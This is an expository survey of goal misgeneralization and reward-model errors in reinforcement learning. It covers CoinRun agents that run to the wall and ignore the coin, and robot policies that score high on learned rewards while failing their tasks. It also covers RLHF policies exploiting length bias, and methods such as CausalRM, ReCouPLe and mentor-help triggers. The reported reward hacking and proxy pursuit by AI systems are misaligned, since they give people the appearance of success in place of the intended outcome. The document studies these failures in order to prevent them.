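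Training also did nothing to make the actor's policy consistent with the critic's value estimates beyond the wall. The wall was solid and the episode ended at the coin, so the critic's low estimates for the far side never discouraged an action. After training, the actor chooses actions without using the critic. Langosco and colleagues therefore warn that an actor could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true values.

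### Color, shape and luck

CoinRun's training levels never separate the coin from the wall, so they leave the same gap as the imaginary log of 1,000 episodes. In the general situation Shah and colleagues describe, two settings of a network's parameters both score well in training but behave differently in the test. Which one training produces depends on random effects, such as the initial weights, and on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to favor some rules over others that fit equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect this bias to favor proxies that use simpler features or give more frequent feedback than the true goal.

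It is hard to predict which features those are. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random location. In the test, it could choose between a yellow gem and a red line. When the red line did not block the way to the gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), which looks like a bias toward color over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find the source of this preference. They first noticed that shrinking the original game's picture to the agent's 64-by-64 view made lines vanish about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. Visibility may therefore explain some of the 89%. They redrew the objects in pure colors, used a small maze without dead ends, and trained 100 agents that differed only in the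 random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, however, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, and they were mostly equally good at reaching the object they preferred.

The explanation is that computers store yellow as full red plus full green, so a network can detect a yellow line in either channel, and training doesn't favor either one. On a black background, an agent that uses only the green channel can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem, while an agent that uses only the red channel can't see a green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by checking whether agents with a stronger preference for green lines over red ones also had a stronger preference for the gem over the red line. The relationship was fairly strong, with an R² of 0.56, but weaker than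 they had expected, and one agent ranked the green line first, the red line second and the gem last. In another batch of 512 agents, which had all learned to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

A later experiment found the opposite bias. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach objects that combined one of three colors with one of four shapes, then offered them pairs of objects to choose between. Shape tended to affect their choices more than color did. The preferences were orderly enough that one score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

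Of the 108 agents, 96 went through a second stage of training with a different goal. They kept some attraction to features of the first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, such as a shape, the agents came to value it more and learned much less about the new feature. So a network's earlier training can determine which of two perfectly correlated features it follows later. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed. This is a weakness, given how seeds affected the results in the yellow-line maze, but patterns across dozens of agents are less sensitive to the choice of seed than any single comparison.

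### Keys and shields

In another of Langosco and colleagues' environments, the agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen and left chests unopened.

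Unlike the wall in CoinRun, a key is a real cause of the reward, though an indirect one rather than a causal parent. An agent with 5 keys and 10 chests could open one more chest if it had a sixth key, but when there are 10 keys and 5 chests, any key after the fifth is useless. The reward function and the way keys open chests are the same in both cases, and only the numbers of keys and chests differ. An agent can therefore learn a causal relation and still fail if it learned that relation only in the range where more keys bring more reward.

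Shah and colleagues report a similar case in which training contained evidence against the wrong goal. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for eating an apple and loses one for colliding with a monster, and a shield destroys the next monster that hits it. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step test episodes, they kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples, even after the monsters were gone. Training had rewarded them for eating apples and never for collecting shields, but valuing shields too highly had reduced their reward only slightly in 25 steps. Agents trained on 100-step episodes experienced stretches without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

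### How many decoupled levels are enough?

The obvious remedy is to move the coin during training. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralization fell sharply when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, and fell further when they did so in more levels. If an agent that ignores the coin hits half of the moved ones by accident, moving the coin in 2% of levels lowers its average reward by only about 0.1 points out of 10, which was evidently enough to affect what it learned.

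Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could move rather than how often. Their agent trained on levels with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and it collected coins anywhere in the level when tested. This is encouraging because the training levels didn't have to cover all the test positions. Even a coin slightly before the wall gives the agent a reason to look for coins, and it could apply what it learned to coins far to the left.

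In one maze environment, an agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was moved. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

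Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy that pursues the proxy can survive training if distinguishing levels are rare enough. To measure how common these levels must be to prevent this, they built three gridworlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. In a maze with cheese usually in the corner and in a version of keys and chests, ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, produced agents that pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In the third gridworld, a maze where the cheese usually lies on a dish and the proxy is to reach the dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Longer training helped slightly there.

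So there is no universal threshold, and the 2% from CoinRun is not a safe rule of thumb. The theorem predicts this, because its tolerance depends on the training run and isn't known beforehand. A designer also has to know which features to vary. Shah and colleagues consider this the core difficulty, because training always leaves many features fixed, and any of them could later change.

### Choosing levels by regret

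Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that an adversary should look for the decoupled levels. The adversary chooses training levels to maximize the agent's regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the agent's own:

regret(π, level) = max over π′ of return(π′, level) − return(π, level)

In an ordinary CoinRun level, an agent that runs to the wall has no regret, because it gets the coin on the way. If the coin is off to one side, the agent gets 0 where 10 was possible, so its regret is 10. Such levels barely affect the average if they are rare, but an adversary can present one every time, and the agent can then reduce its regret only by learning to go to the coin. Regret is a better target for the adversary here than low return. In a maze where the cheese is walled in, every agent gets 0, so an adversary seeking low returns could waste the training on levels that no agent can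 solve. Regret in those levels is zero, so an adversary seeking high regret has no reason to choose them.

The minimax expected regret objective is to find the policy with the smallest expected regret under the adversary's worst mixture of levels. The paper proves that a policy within ε of this optimum is also within ε of the best possible return when deployed on any mixture of the levels available to the adversary. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero, since a policy that sees which level it is in can act optimally in each one. A policy within ε of the optimum therefore has worst-case regret of at most ε, and the deployment mixture can't produce more regret than the worst mixture. This bound doesn't depend on the share of distinguishing levels in the original training distribution.

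This guarantee is stronger than the theorem about ordinary training mainly because it assumes more. An agent can fail on rare levels and still get within ε of the best average return, but keeping regret below ε on every level already amounts to solving the rare ones. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole level. If it can't, any policy may incur regret on some levels, and the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on this unavoidable regret. This is the case in CoinRun, where much of the level is off-screen.

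The experiments approximated the adversary in two ways. Robust prioritized level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one or the reverse. Each method estimated the best possible return as either the highest return the agent had ever achieved on that level or the exact value from an algorithm that solves the maze.

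In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every combination generalized correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10%. ACCEL with exact regret generalized correctly in all three environments at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. However, this result depends on giving the algorithm the best achievable return for each level in advance, a setup included to simulate better estimators than exist today.

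With the cruder estimate of regret, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. For example, an agent might never have opened more than one chest in a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, and still open one. Its best result so far equals its current result, so the estimated regret is zero, though the true regret is about two chests. The adversary therefore discards a level that the agent needs. The distinguishing levels have few chests, so the agent is unlikely to correct the estimate by opening more of them by luck. ACCEL's freedom to edit levels seems to have led it to choose less useful ones than simple replay did.

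The adversary also has to be able to reach decoupled levels. If their share is zero, replay can't find any, however good its estimate of regret. ACCEL can still succeed if its edits can create them, for instance by moving the cheese independently of the corner. The designer then doesn't have to know which correlate the agent will pick up, but somebody has to have built a generator or an editor that can separate the cause from the correlate. For cases where nothing available before deployment separates them, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as an agent that asks a mentor in unfamiliar situations.

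The reward also has to be right on the levels the adversary finds, which are the unusual ones a designer is least likely to have thought about. If the designer of the coin game wanted agents to finish levels, ordinary training would probably have produced agents that did so by accident. A regret-maximizing adversary would find the levels where the coin is not at the finish, and train the agent on them until it went for the coin.

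## Reward models that learn the wrong cause from human preferences

In CoinRun, the reward function was correct throughout training, and the agent still learned to pursue the wrong goal. For many tasks, nobody can write a correct reward function, so developers learn one from people's judgments. A person compares two trajectories, or two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy to earn a high predicted reward. The reward model can itself learn the wrong cause of people's choices, a stage before the policy is trained.

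### What a comparison leaves open

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns rewards into choice probabilities. The probability that a person prefers trajectory B to trajectory A is

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r(τ) is the sum of the predicted rewards over all steps of τ. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference r(B) − r(A) matters. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and if B leads by 2, it is 88%.

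Comparisons can't separate features that always vary together. Suppose the predicted reward in the coin game is w₁ × coin + w₂ × wall. A comparison then gives information only about w₁ × Δcoin + w₂ × Δwall, where Δ is the difference between the two episodes. The two differences are always equal in the training log, so the data constrain the sum w₁ + w₂ but not the individual weights. Pairing each of the 600 successes with each of the 400 failures gives 240,000 comparisons, but they all constrain only this sum.

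### Three robots that earned high predicted reward

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) studies this problem in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known reward function, which the researchers used to train an expert policy. They made the expert act at random between 0% and 100% of the time to get trajectories of varying quality, and used the known reward function to label the better trajectory in each pair. They then trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to train a policy.

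The table shows the results with 52,326 comparisons. In each pair of numbers, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Predicted reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10.0% / 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60.3% / 99.0% |
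| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1.3% / 97.0% |

In every task, the reward model scored the bad policy above the good one, so reinforcement learning didn't just fail to find a good policy. Tien and colleagues call this problem reward misidentification, where a learned reward has low test error but leads to poor behavior when a policy optimizes it.

In Feeding, the true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth. In most training trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the signed difference between the two positions predicts reward about as well as the distance does. The reward model learned the signed difference, so its predicted reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the person's head. As with the keys in the previous section, the model learned a real cause but used it in a way that works only within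 the training range. The spoon's position relative to the mouth is a causal parent of reward, so this error isn't strictly reliance on a spurious correlate.

More comparisons helped in Feeding, where the success rate rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with 52,326. The other two tasks barely improved. In Reacher, success rose from 4% to 10%, but the true reward got worse. The amount of new evidence grew more slowly than the number of comparisons, because the researchers compared every pair in sets of 40, 120 and 324 trajectories, so 67 times as many comparisons came from only eight times as many trajectories.

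In Reacher, the reward model did learn from spurious correlates. Its inputs included the arm's joint angles, its angular velocity and the target's absolute coordinates, none of which directly affects the true reward. The trained policy folded the arm and spun it, because high speed correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data. Suppose the model gives a reward of 0.01 per unit of speed. At a speed of 5, this adds only 0.05 per step, which would rarely change a comparison, but at a speed of 200 it adds 2. Removing these distractor features improved the policy drastically, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, because the main error there concerned a true cause.

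Making the reward model larger didn't reliably help either. The policy improved steadily with reward model size only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher with the same amount of data, performance rose at first, then fell below that of the smallest network.

Hiding a cause of reward was worse. When Tien and colleagues removed the food's location from the reward model's inputs in Feeding, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in only 4% of attempts. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of attempts without seeing the food, so the reward model needed this information even though the policy didn't. With the food visible, the learned reward led to 97.3% success in this experiment, compared with 60.3% in the main one. Tien and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy, which makes Feeding weaker evidence than the other two tasks.

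Reward learning failed on Itch Scratching even when the reward model's inputs included all the causes of reward and no distractors. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since its last contact and doesn't press too hard. The model didn't learn to combine these conditions, and performance improved sharply when the researchers supplied a ready-made feature for "scratched". On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, only the smallest dataset produced a clearly misidentified reward. The true reward there depends mostly on forward speed, which was a direct input to the model.

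### Optimization produces the shift

Researchers had to move the coin to expose the fault in CoinRun, but in these robot tasks the fault appeared without any change to the environment. The reward model learned from trajectories in which fast motion was only loosely related to success. Reinforcement learning then trained the policy to maximize the model's score, which led it to states in which the arm spins fast and never reaches the target. Training the policy therefore separates the cause of reward from its correlate, and the better the policy optimizes a mistaken reward, the further it can move from the data that made the reward look accurate. An imitator also changes its own inputs, but reward optimization specifically favors errors that raise the predicted reward.

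Tien and colleagues use two measures to show this. One is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which measures the distance between two reward functions without training a policy on either. It first removes differences that can't affect which policy is best, then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of states and actions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

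The EPIC distance depends on which states are used to compute it. On the reward model's training distribution, a network with three layers of 256 units was slightly closer to the true reward than a smaller network, at 0.210 compared with 0.233. On the states that occurred during reinforcement learning, it was further away, at 0.707 compared with 0.598. By EPIC's formula, the larger network's correlation with the true reward fell from about 0.91 to zero. Errors in the preference labels had a similar but much smaller effect. When the food was hidden in the Feeding task, however, the distance was already 0.684 on the training distribution, so EPIC could have revealed that fault before policy training. EPIC can't serve as a safety check when the true reward is unknown, because it needs that reward for comparison.

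The second measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the states and actions in the reward model's training data and those the policy reaches. The researchers add the divergences in both directions, which they estimate with a classifier trained to distinguish the two sets. In Feeding, the sum was 4.7 with the food visible and 45.7 with it hidden. Removing distractors lowered the sum from 18.7 to 8.6 in Itch Scratching but raised it from 4.7 to 7.0 in Feeding. The divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the training data, and even a good policy may have to move away from that data.

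When Tien and colleagues penalized this divergence while training the policy, performance got even worse. They tried penalties of several strengths, based on a fixed classifier, and suggest that the policy learned to exploit the classifier's errors as well. They also tried collecting new preferences on the policy's own behavior, much as DAgger collects new labels for an imitator. In each of 50 rounds, they added comparisons involving ten new trajectories and retrained both networks, but the policy still performed poorly. They describe this experiment as preliminary but consider interactive data collection promising.

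### When longer answers score higher

Language models go through the same procedure in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to a prompt, and the reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a score. The best-studied correlate is length. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plots the scores of 4,000 responses under a reward model trained on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. It finds that longer responses tend to score higher, and treats this as contrary to what people intend.

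Policies exploit the correlation between response length and reward. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that most of the gain in reward during RLHF came from longer responses in the three settings they studied. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, training reproduced most of the downstream improvement. They attribute the problem mainly to reward models, which pick up length biases in the preference data.

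It is less clear whether length is a spurious correlate of people's choices. A longer answer may win because it is more complete, in which case padding it with empty sentences wouldn't help. But some people may like long answers, and then length is a direct cause of the preference label, though not of the quality that developers care about. A reward model that predicted these people's choices perfectly would reproduce their bias toward length. The designer of the coin game faced the same ambiguity if she used the coin as a marker for finishing levels.

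*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) also shows that users' own objectives can confound preference data. For example, a user's purpose may affect both what she asks and which answer she likes. The paper recommends targeted interventions when collecting preferences, because passively collected comparisons have inherent limits. To isolate the effect of length, researchers could show people two answers with the same content but different amounts of padding.

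Some methods instead require the developer to name the correlate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a small model to learn how reward varies with length, without assuming the relationship is linear, and then corrects for the effect. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a penalty that discourages the reward model from depending on a chosen variable. Increasing the penalty moved shorter responses up the ranking. In both cases, the developer adds the judgment that length is irrelevant. That judgment may be wrong if a user asked for a detailed explanation, and the correction could then penalize a useful answer. These methods also don't correct for correlates the developer didn't name.

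### CausalRM splits the representation in two

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to remove correlates that nobody has named. Their method, CausalRM, starts with h, the language model's internal representation of a prompt and response. An encoder converts h into two sets of numbers. The first, z_c, has 128 entries and should contain the causes of human preference. The second, z_nc, has 512 and should contain everything else, such as length and style. The reward is a weighted sum of the entries in z_c alone. Training minimizes

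L = L_pref + λ₁ KL_c + λ₂ KL_nc + λ₃ L_rec − λ₄ L_adv

and each λ sets the weight of a term:

- L_pref is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, computed from z_c.
- KL_c and KL_nc keep the two sets of numbers close to a standard normal distribution, which limits how much information about h each can carry.
- L_rec is the error in reconstructing h from both sets together, so the encoder can't simply discard information.
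- L_adv is the error of a second predictor, the adversary, which tries to predict preferences from z_nc. The adversary learns to reduce this error while the encoder learns to increase it.

These losses sort features by whether they predict preference, not by whether they cause it. Suppose the longer response wins 70% of comparisons. Length then helps z_c predict preferences, and if it stays in z_nc, it helps the adversary predict them too. Both L_pref and L_adv therefore push length toward z_c, the part that determines reward. The limit on information in z_c pushes the other way, but length is simple and may need little capacity.

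Yang and colleagues prove that z_c can be recovered up to an invertible transformation, so the learned version contains the same information, possibly in a different form. However, the proof assumes several environments in which the spurious features vary, and a learned z_c whose distribution is the same in all of them. Unlike the invariance penalties used for rewards inferred from demonstrations, the training loss doesn't compare environments. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that CausalRM separates causes from correlates, so the case for the method depends on its experiments.

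The experiments used language models with 7 billion parameters on mathematics and open-ended dialogue. The table compares CausalRM with a standard reward model and two alternatives, InfoRM and GoalRM. InfoRM limits the information in a single representation, and GoalRM trains its representation to distinguish good from bad responses by the goals they lead to. All values are percentages, averaged over several datasets.

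| Test | Standard | InfoRM | GoalRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy, mathematics | 67.9 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 70.1 |
| The same, new datasets | 83.0 | 82.5 | 82.2 | 85.6 |
| Preference accuracy, dialogue | 70.6 | 70.8 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| The same, new datasets | 59.7 | 59.8 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Dialogue accuracy with a planted phrase | 59.2 | 66.8 | 62.2 | 70.6 |
| Reward falls when a correct final answer becomes wrong | 65.0 | 29.1 | 70.1 | 86.1 |
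| Correct answers by the trained policy, mathematics | 67.8 | 48.0 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| The same, new datasets | 83.1 | 49.9 | 88.5 | 89.6 |

CausalRM beats the best alternative by one to three points on ordinary preference tests. The new mathematics datasets aren't a very demanding test of a shift, since every reward model did better on them than on the familiar ones. In dialogue, a language-model judge preferred the CausalRM policy in 54.8% of familiar cases and the standard policy in 12.1%, with the rest tied. Two other judges also favored CausalRM, although language-model judges may share some of the biases in question.

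Yang and colleagues ran a cleaner test of a correlate by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred training responses and 20% of rejected ones. At test time, they added it to 30% of each kind. The standard model lost 11.4 points compared with training on clean data, while CausalRM lost 1.7. The paper calls this sycophantic bias, but adding a fixed opening phrase is a poor test of a model's tendency to agree with users' opinions. If the additions were independent, the phrase appeared only in the preferred response in 64% of training pairs and only in the rejected one in 4%, so the 4% provided some direct evidence against relying on it.

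To test for length bias, the researchers grouped correct mathematical solutions by length and compared the groups' average normalized rewards. The standard deviation between groups was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.12 for ODIN, which gives length its own reward component, and 0.09 for the penalty from *Beyond Reward Hacking*, even though the latter two methods explicitly target length. The other reward models in this test favored shorter solutions, so length bias doesn't always favor long answers.

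Format caused InfoRM's collapse in mathematics. Its policy often left out the box that the scoring program required around the final answer, but the predicted reward stayed high. Format is therefore a causal parent of the measured score, even if it has nothing to do with the quality of the reasoning.

The best evidence that CausalRM tracks a cause comes from tests that edited only the final answer. Replacing a correct answer with a wrong one lowered CausalRM's reward in 86.1% of cases, and replacing a wrong answer with a correct one raised it in 86.6%. These edits are close to an intervention on the variable that determines whether a solution is correct. In about one case in seven, the reward moved in the wrong direction or didn't change.

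Ablation experiments, which remove one component at a time, fit the view that limiting information matters a great deal. Without either KL penalty, accuracy fell by 9.7 points on familiar mathematics and by 24.6 points with the planted phrase. Removing the adversary lowered accuracy by only 3.1 and 3.3 points, respectively. But limiting information isn't enough by itself, since InfoRM also does this and performed worse.

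CausalRM gets no new information about which features are causes. It assumes that a compact representation that predicts preference will favor causes over correlates. If that assumption is wrong for a dataset, z_c, the part of the representation that the reward uses, can contain the correlate, and the adversary will help remove the correlate from the part that the reward ignores.

### A reason for each choice

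Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, ask people for the missing information. Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A fixed language model converts the reason into a vector ψ and the task description into a vector θ. A trainable network converts the trajectory into a vector φ, and the predicted reward is the inner product φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

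φ_along = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_along

Each part contributes to the reward through its inner product with θ. The main loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula only to the contribution from the part along the reason, so that part has to explain the choice. The stricter version, ReCouPLe-EC, also penalizes any difference between the two trajectories in the other part's contribution. The looser version, ReCouPLe-IC, only encourages the trajectories to differ more in the contribution along the reason than in the other one. Both versions include a term that keeps the part along the reason from accounting for the whole reward.

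To test the method, the researchers put a large and a small cube in front of a simulated robot, which had to handle the larger one. The larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up, and always blue when the task was to place it in a bin. The test swapped the colors. Each task had 1,000 comparisons, and a program generated the choices and reasons.

| Reward model, trained on both tasks unless noted | Pick, colors swapped | Place, colors swapped |
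|---|---|---|
| Standard, one task at a time | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Standard | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Reasons as an extra prediction task | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 63.3% | 80.7% |

The reported gain of up to 1.5 times in reward accuracy matches the rise from 54% to 82% on Pick. Since guessing gives 50%, accuracy rose from near chance to a useful but imperfect level. But with four tasks, ReCouPLe-EC scored 86.0% on pulling the larger cube, below the standard model's 90.7%. With camera images as input, the standard single-task model scored only 16.7% on Pick, so it usually followed the color. ReCouPLe-EC scored 70.7% with two tasks and 96.0% with four.

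The stated reason alone doesn't determine what the network encodes along ψ, because red and large coincide in the picking data and a network could satisfy the loss by encoding redness. The placing data separate size from color, since there the same reason accompanies a blue cube. The standard model is also trained on both tasks, but it can learn "red for picking, blue for placing". The shared reason makes that harder, although a network might still identify the task from the trajectory. ReCouPLe therefore seems to benefit from both the stated reason and the change in color between tasks.

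Hwang and colleagues based their claim of a twofold gain in downstream performance on a different set of tasks. They trained reward models on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it over a wall to a goal. They then tested the models on lifting and placing the puck without a wall, a task for which they supplied no comparisons. The true reward was a sum of components such as grip and lift, and the program usually chose as its reason a component on which the preferred trajectory had a large advantage.

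ReCouPLe-EC reached 66.3% accuracy on the new task, compared with 54.7% for the standard model. The researchers then used each model to assign rewards to recorded trajectories of mixed quality and trained a policy on them. They report that policies trained with their method performed up to twice as well as the alternatives. In these experiments, reward accuracy on shifted data correlated strongly with policy success (0.924). This is consistent with the findings of Tien and colleagues, because their misleading accuracies came from test data that resembled the training data.

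ReCouPLe also worked when reasons were missing or reworded. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, ReCouPLe-EC still scored 78.3% on Pick with swapped colors. With 16 paraphrases, some of which mentioned the cube's color as well as its size, it scored 86.7%.

False reasons are a greater danger. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons real people give may be unreliable, but they didn't test false ones. If someone chooses the larger cube but says she chose it for its color, the main loss trains the model to explain the choice by color, and the strict version also penalizes the model for using size. A false reason can also sound right. Someone might choose the longer of two chatbot answers because it is longer, but say that it is more accurate. If the answers are equally accurate, length may be the only difference that could explain the choice, and the network could learn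 to encode length as accuracy.

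## Whether an agent's own signals notice the moved coin

ReCouPLe collects extra information from people during reward model training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that an agent could also ask for help in deployment, when it meets an unfamiliar situation. To do so, the agent needs a signal that changes when it should ask. In CoinRun, it should ask when a coin appears somewhere other than the end of the level, which is easy to identify.

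Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent's own signals could reveal that the coin had moved. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the far right, so that it learned to run right, and a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. At every step, a trigger computed a number, and if that number crossed a threshold, the expert chose that step's action. A coin is worth 10 points, so dividing the average reward by 10 gives the share of coins collected.

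Trinh and colleagues measured the help budget as the percentage of steps on which the agent asked for help, and compared triggers at equal budgets. They did not penalize the agent for asking.

### Seven triggers and a random one

| Trigger | Where the number comes from | What it computes | The agent asks if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max probability | Policy's output | Probability of the likeliest action | Low |
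| Max logit | Policy's output | Highest raw score of any action | Low |
| Sampled probability | Policy's output | Probability of the action the policy drew | Low |
| Sampled logit | Policy's output | Raw score of the action the policy drew | Low |
| Entropy | Policy's output | How evenly the probability is spread over the actions | High |
| Deep SVDD, raw | Screen image | Distance from typical training images | High |
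| Deep SVDD, latent | Policy's penultimate layer | Distance from typical training features | High |
| Random | Nothing | A fixed chance of asking at each step | – |

A logit is the score a network gives an action before it converts the scores into probabilities. Deep SVDD is an anomaly detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs into as small a sphere as possible. A new input's novelty score is how far from the sphere's center the network maps it.

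Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds using the ordinary levels. For max probability, they recorded the value at every step and used percentiles as thresholds. A threshold at the 20th percentile therefore makes the agent ask on 20% of steps in ordinary levels. The agent also asked on very close to 20% of steps in the levels with moved coins, and the rates matched just as closely at other percentiles. Moving the coin barely changed how often the agent was unsure of its next action.

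All seven triggers increased the number of coins collected compared with the agent acting alone, even on small budgets. Trinh and colleagues plot reward against budget and don't report individual coin rates. The five output-based triggers did not differ significantly from one another. Deep SVDD did only slightly better on raw images, but clearly better on the agent's features.

The random trigger significantly outperformed all five output-based triggers and roughly matched Deep SVDD. This undercuts the first result. A random trigger has no information about the situation, so it improves performance only because the expert is better than the agent at these levels. A trigger that does worse than random at the same budget calls in the expert at the wrong times.

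The recordings confirm this for the output-based triggers. The agent asked for help most often when it had reached the far wall, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of the level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that by the time it reaches the wall, the agent has realized there is no coin. A simpler explanation is that training episodes ended as soon as the agent reached the wall, so it had never had to act there and could be unsure what to do next even without any information about a coin. Beside a coin in the middle of the level, it had good reason to be sure of its next action, because moving right had nearly always led to reward. The output-based triggers measure uncertainty about the next move, so they can miss a mistake about the goal.

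Early requests are also more useful. Suppose the agent spends ten steps within reach of a coin and asks for help at random on 20% of steps. The chance that the expert controls at least one of those steps is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and one well-timed jump may be enough. At the wall, the expert can move the agent back toward a coin it has passed, but only one step per request, and the agent heads right again as soon as it stops asking.

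Deep SVDD on the agent's features spread its requests over the whole level, but Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between those requests and the appearance of a coin. Its advantage over the output-based triggers may therefore have the same cause as the random trigger's.

### Ledges as a substitute for the coin

To find out how much better a trigger could be, Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two asking policies on the levels with moved coins. At each step, an asking policy decides whether the agent or the expert acts. Trinh and colleagues call the policies skylines, because a real deployment would rarely allow such training. One received the raw image, and the other the features from the agent's penultimate layer. Both did far better than every trigger, and better than the expert playing alone.

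Trinh and colleagues then compared how often each skyline asked for help with and without a coin present:

| Skyline's input | Asked with coin present | Asked with coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The image skyline consistently triggered requests for help when the coin was in the middle of the level. The feature skyline triggered them near ledges, where the agent has to choose between walking on and jumping. Many coins in these levels lay on ledges, so help at a ledge often led the agent to a coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin, which would explain why no trigger based on that state responds to it.

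The test supports only the weaker conclusion that information about the coin was probably either missing from the agent's features or hard to extract. The image skyline shows that asking when a coin appears is worthwhile, and that reinforcement learning can discover this from these levels. The same kind of training didn't discover it with only the features as input. But the feature skyline had learned a strategy that worked well without the coin, so using any faint trace of the coin would have improved its results little. Training a classifier to read the coin's position from the features would test this more directly, but Trinh and colleagues don't report doing so. They also examined only one layer, so an earlier layer could still encode the coin.

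The percentages are also hard to interpret. The feature skyline asked about half as often when a coin was present. If the two sets of frames had differed only in the coin, this gap would show that the features respond to it. The conclusion that they don't respond therefore holds only if the frames also differed in other ways, such as the number of ledges. Langosco and colleagues' agent also missed visible coins somewhat less often than invisible ones. An image can affect the action only through the penultimate layer, so in that agent the layer must have carried at least some information about the coin.

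Trinh and colleagues blame PPO, the training algorithm, for ignoring anything not immediately relevant to reward. But the reward depended on the coin, and Shah and colleagues' agent ignored coins after training with a different algorithm.

### Newer rules for yielding control

The same four researchers ran a much larger comparison in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025). They tested 23 methods in 19 environments: three small grid worlds, 11 video games and five tasks for a robot arm. Unlike in the earlier study, using help reduced the agent's reward. Each step under the expert's control subtracted α × R̄, where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α ranges up to 1. At α = 1, an agent that hands over the whole task earns about zero. Each method's score combines its results over several values of α.

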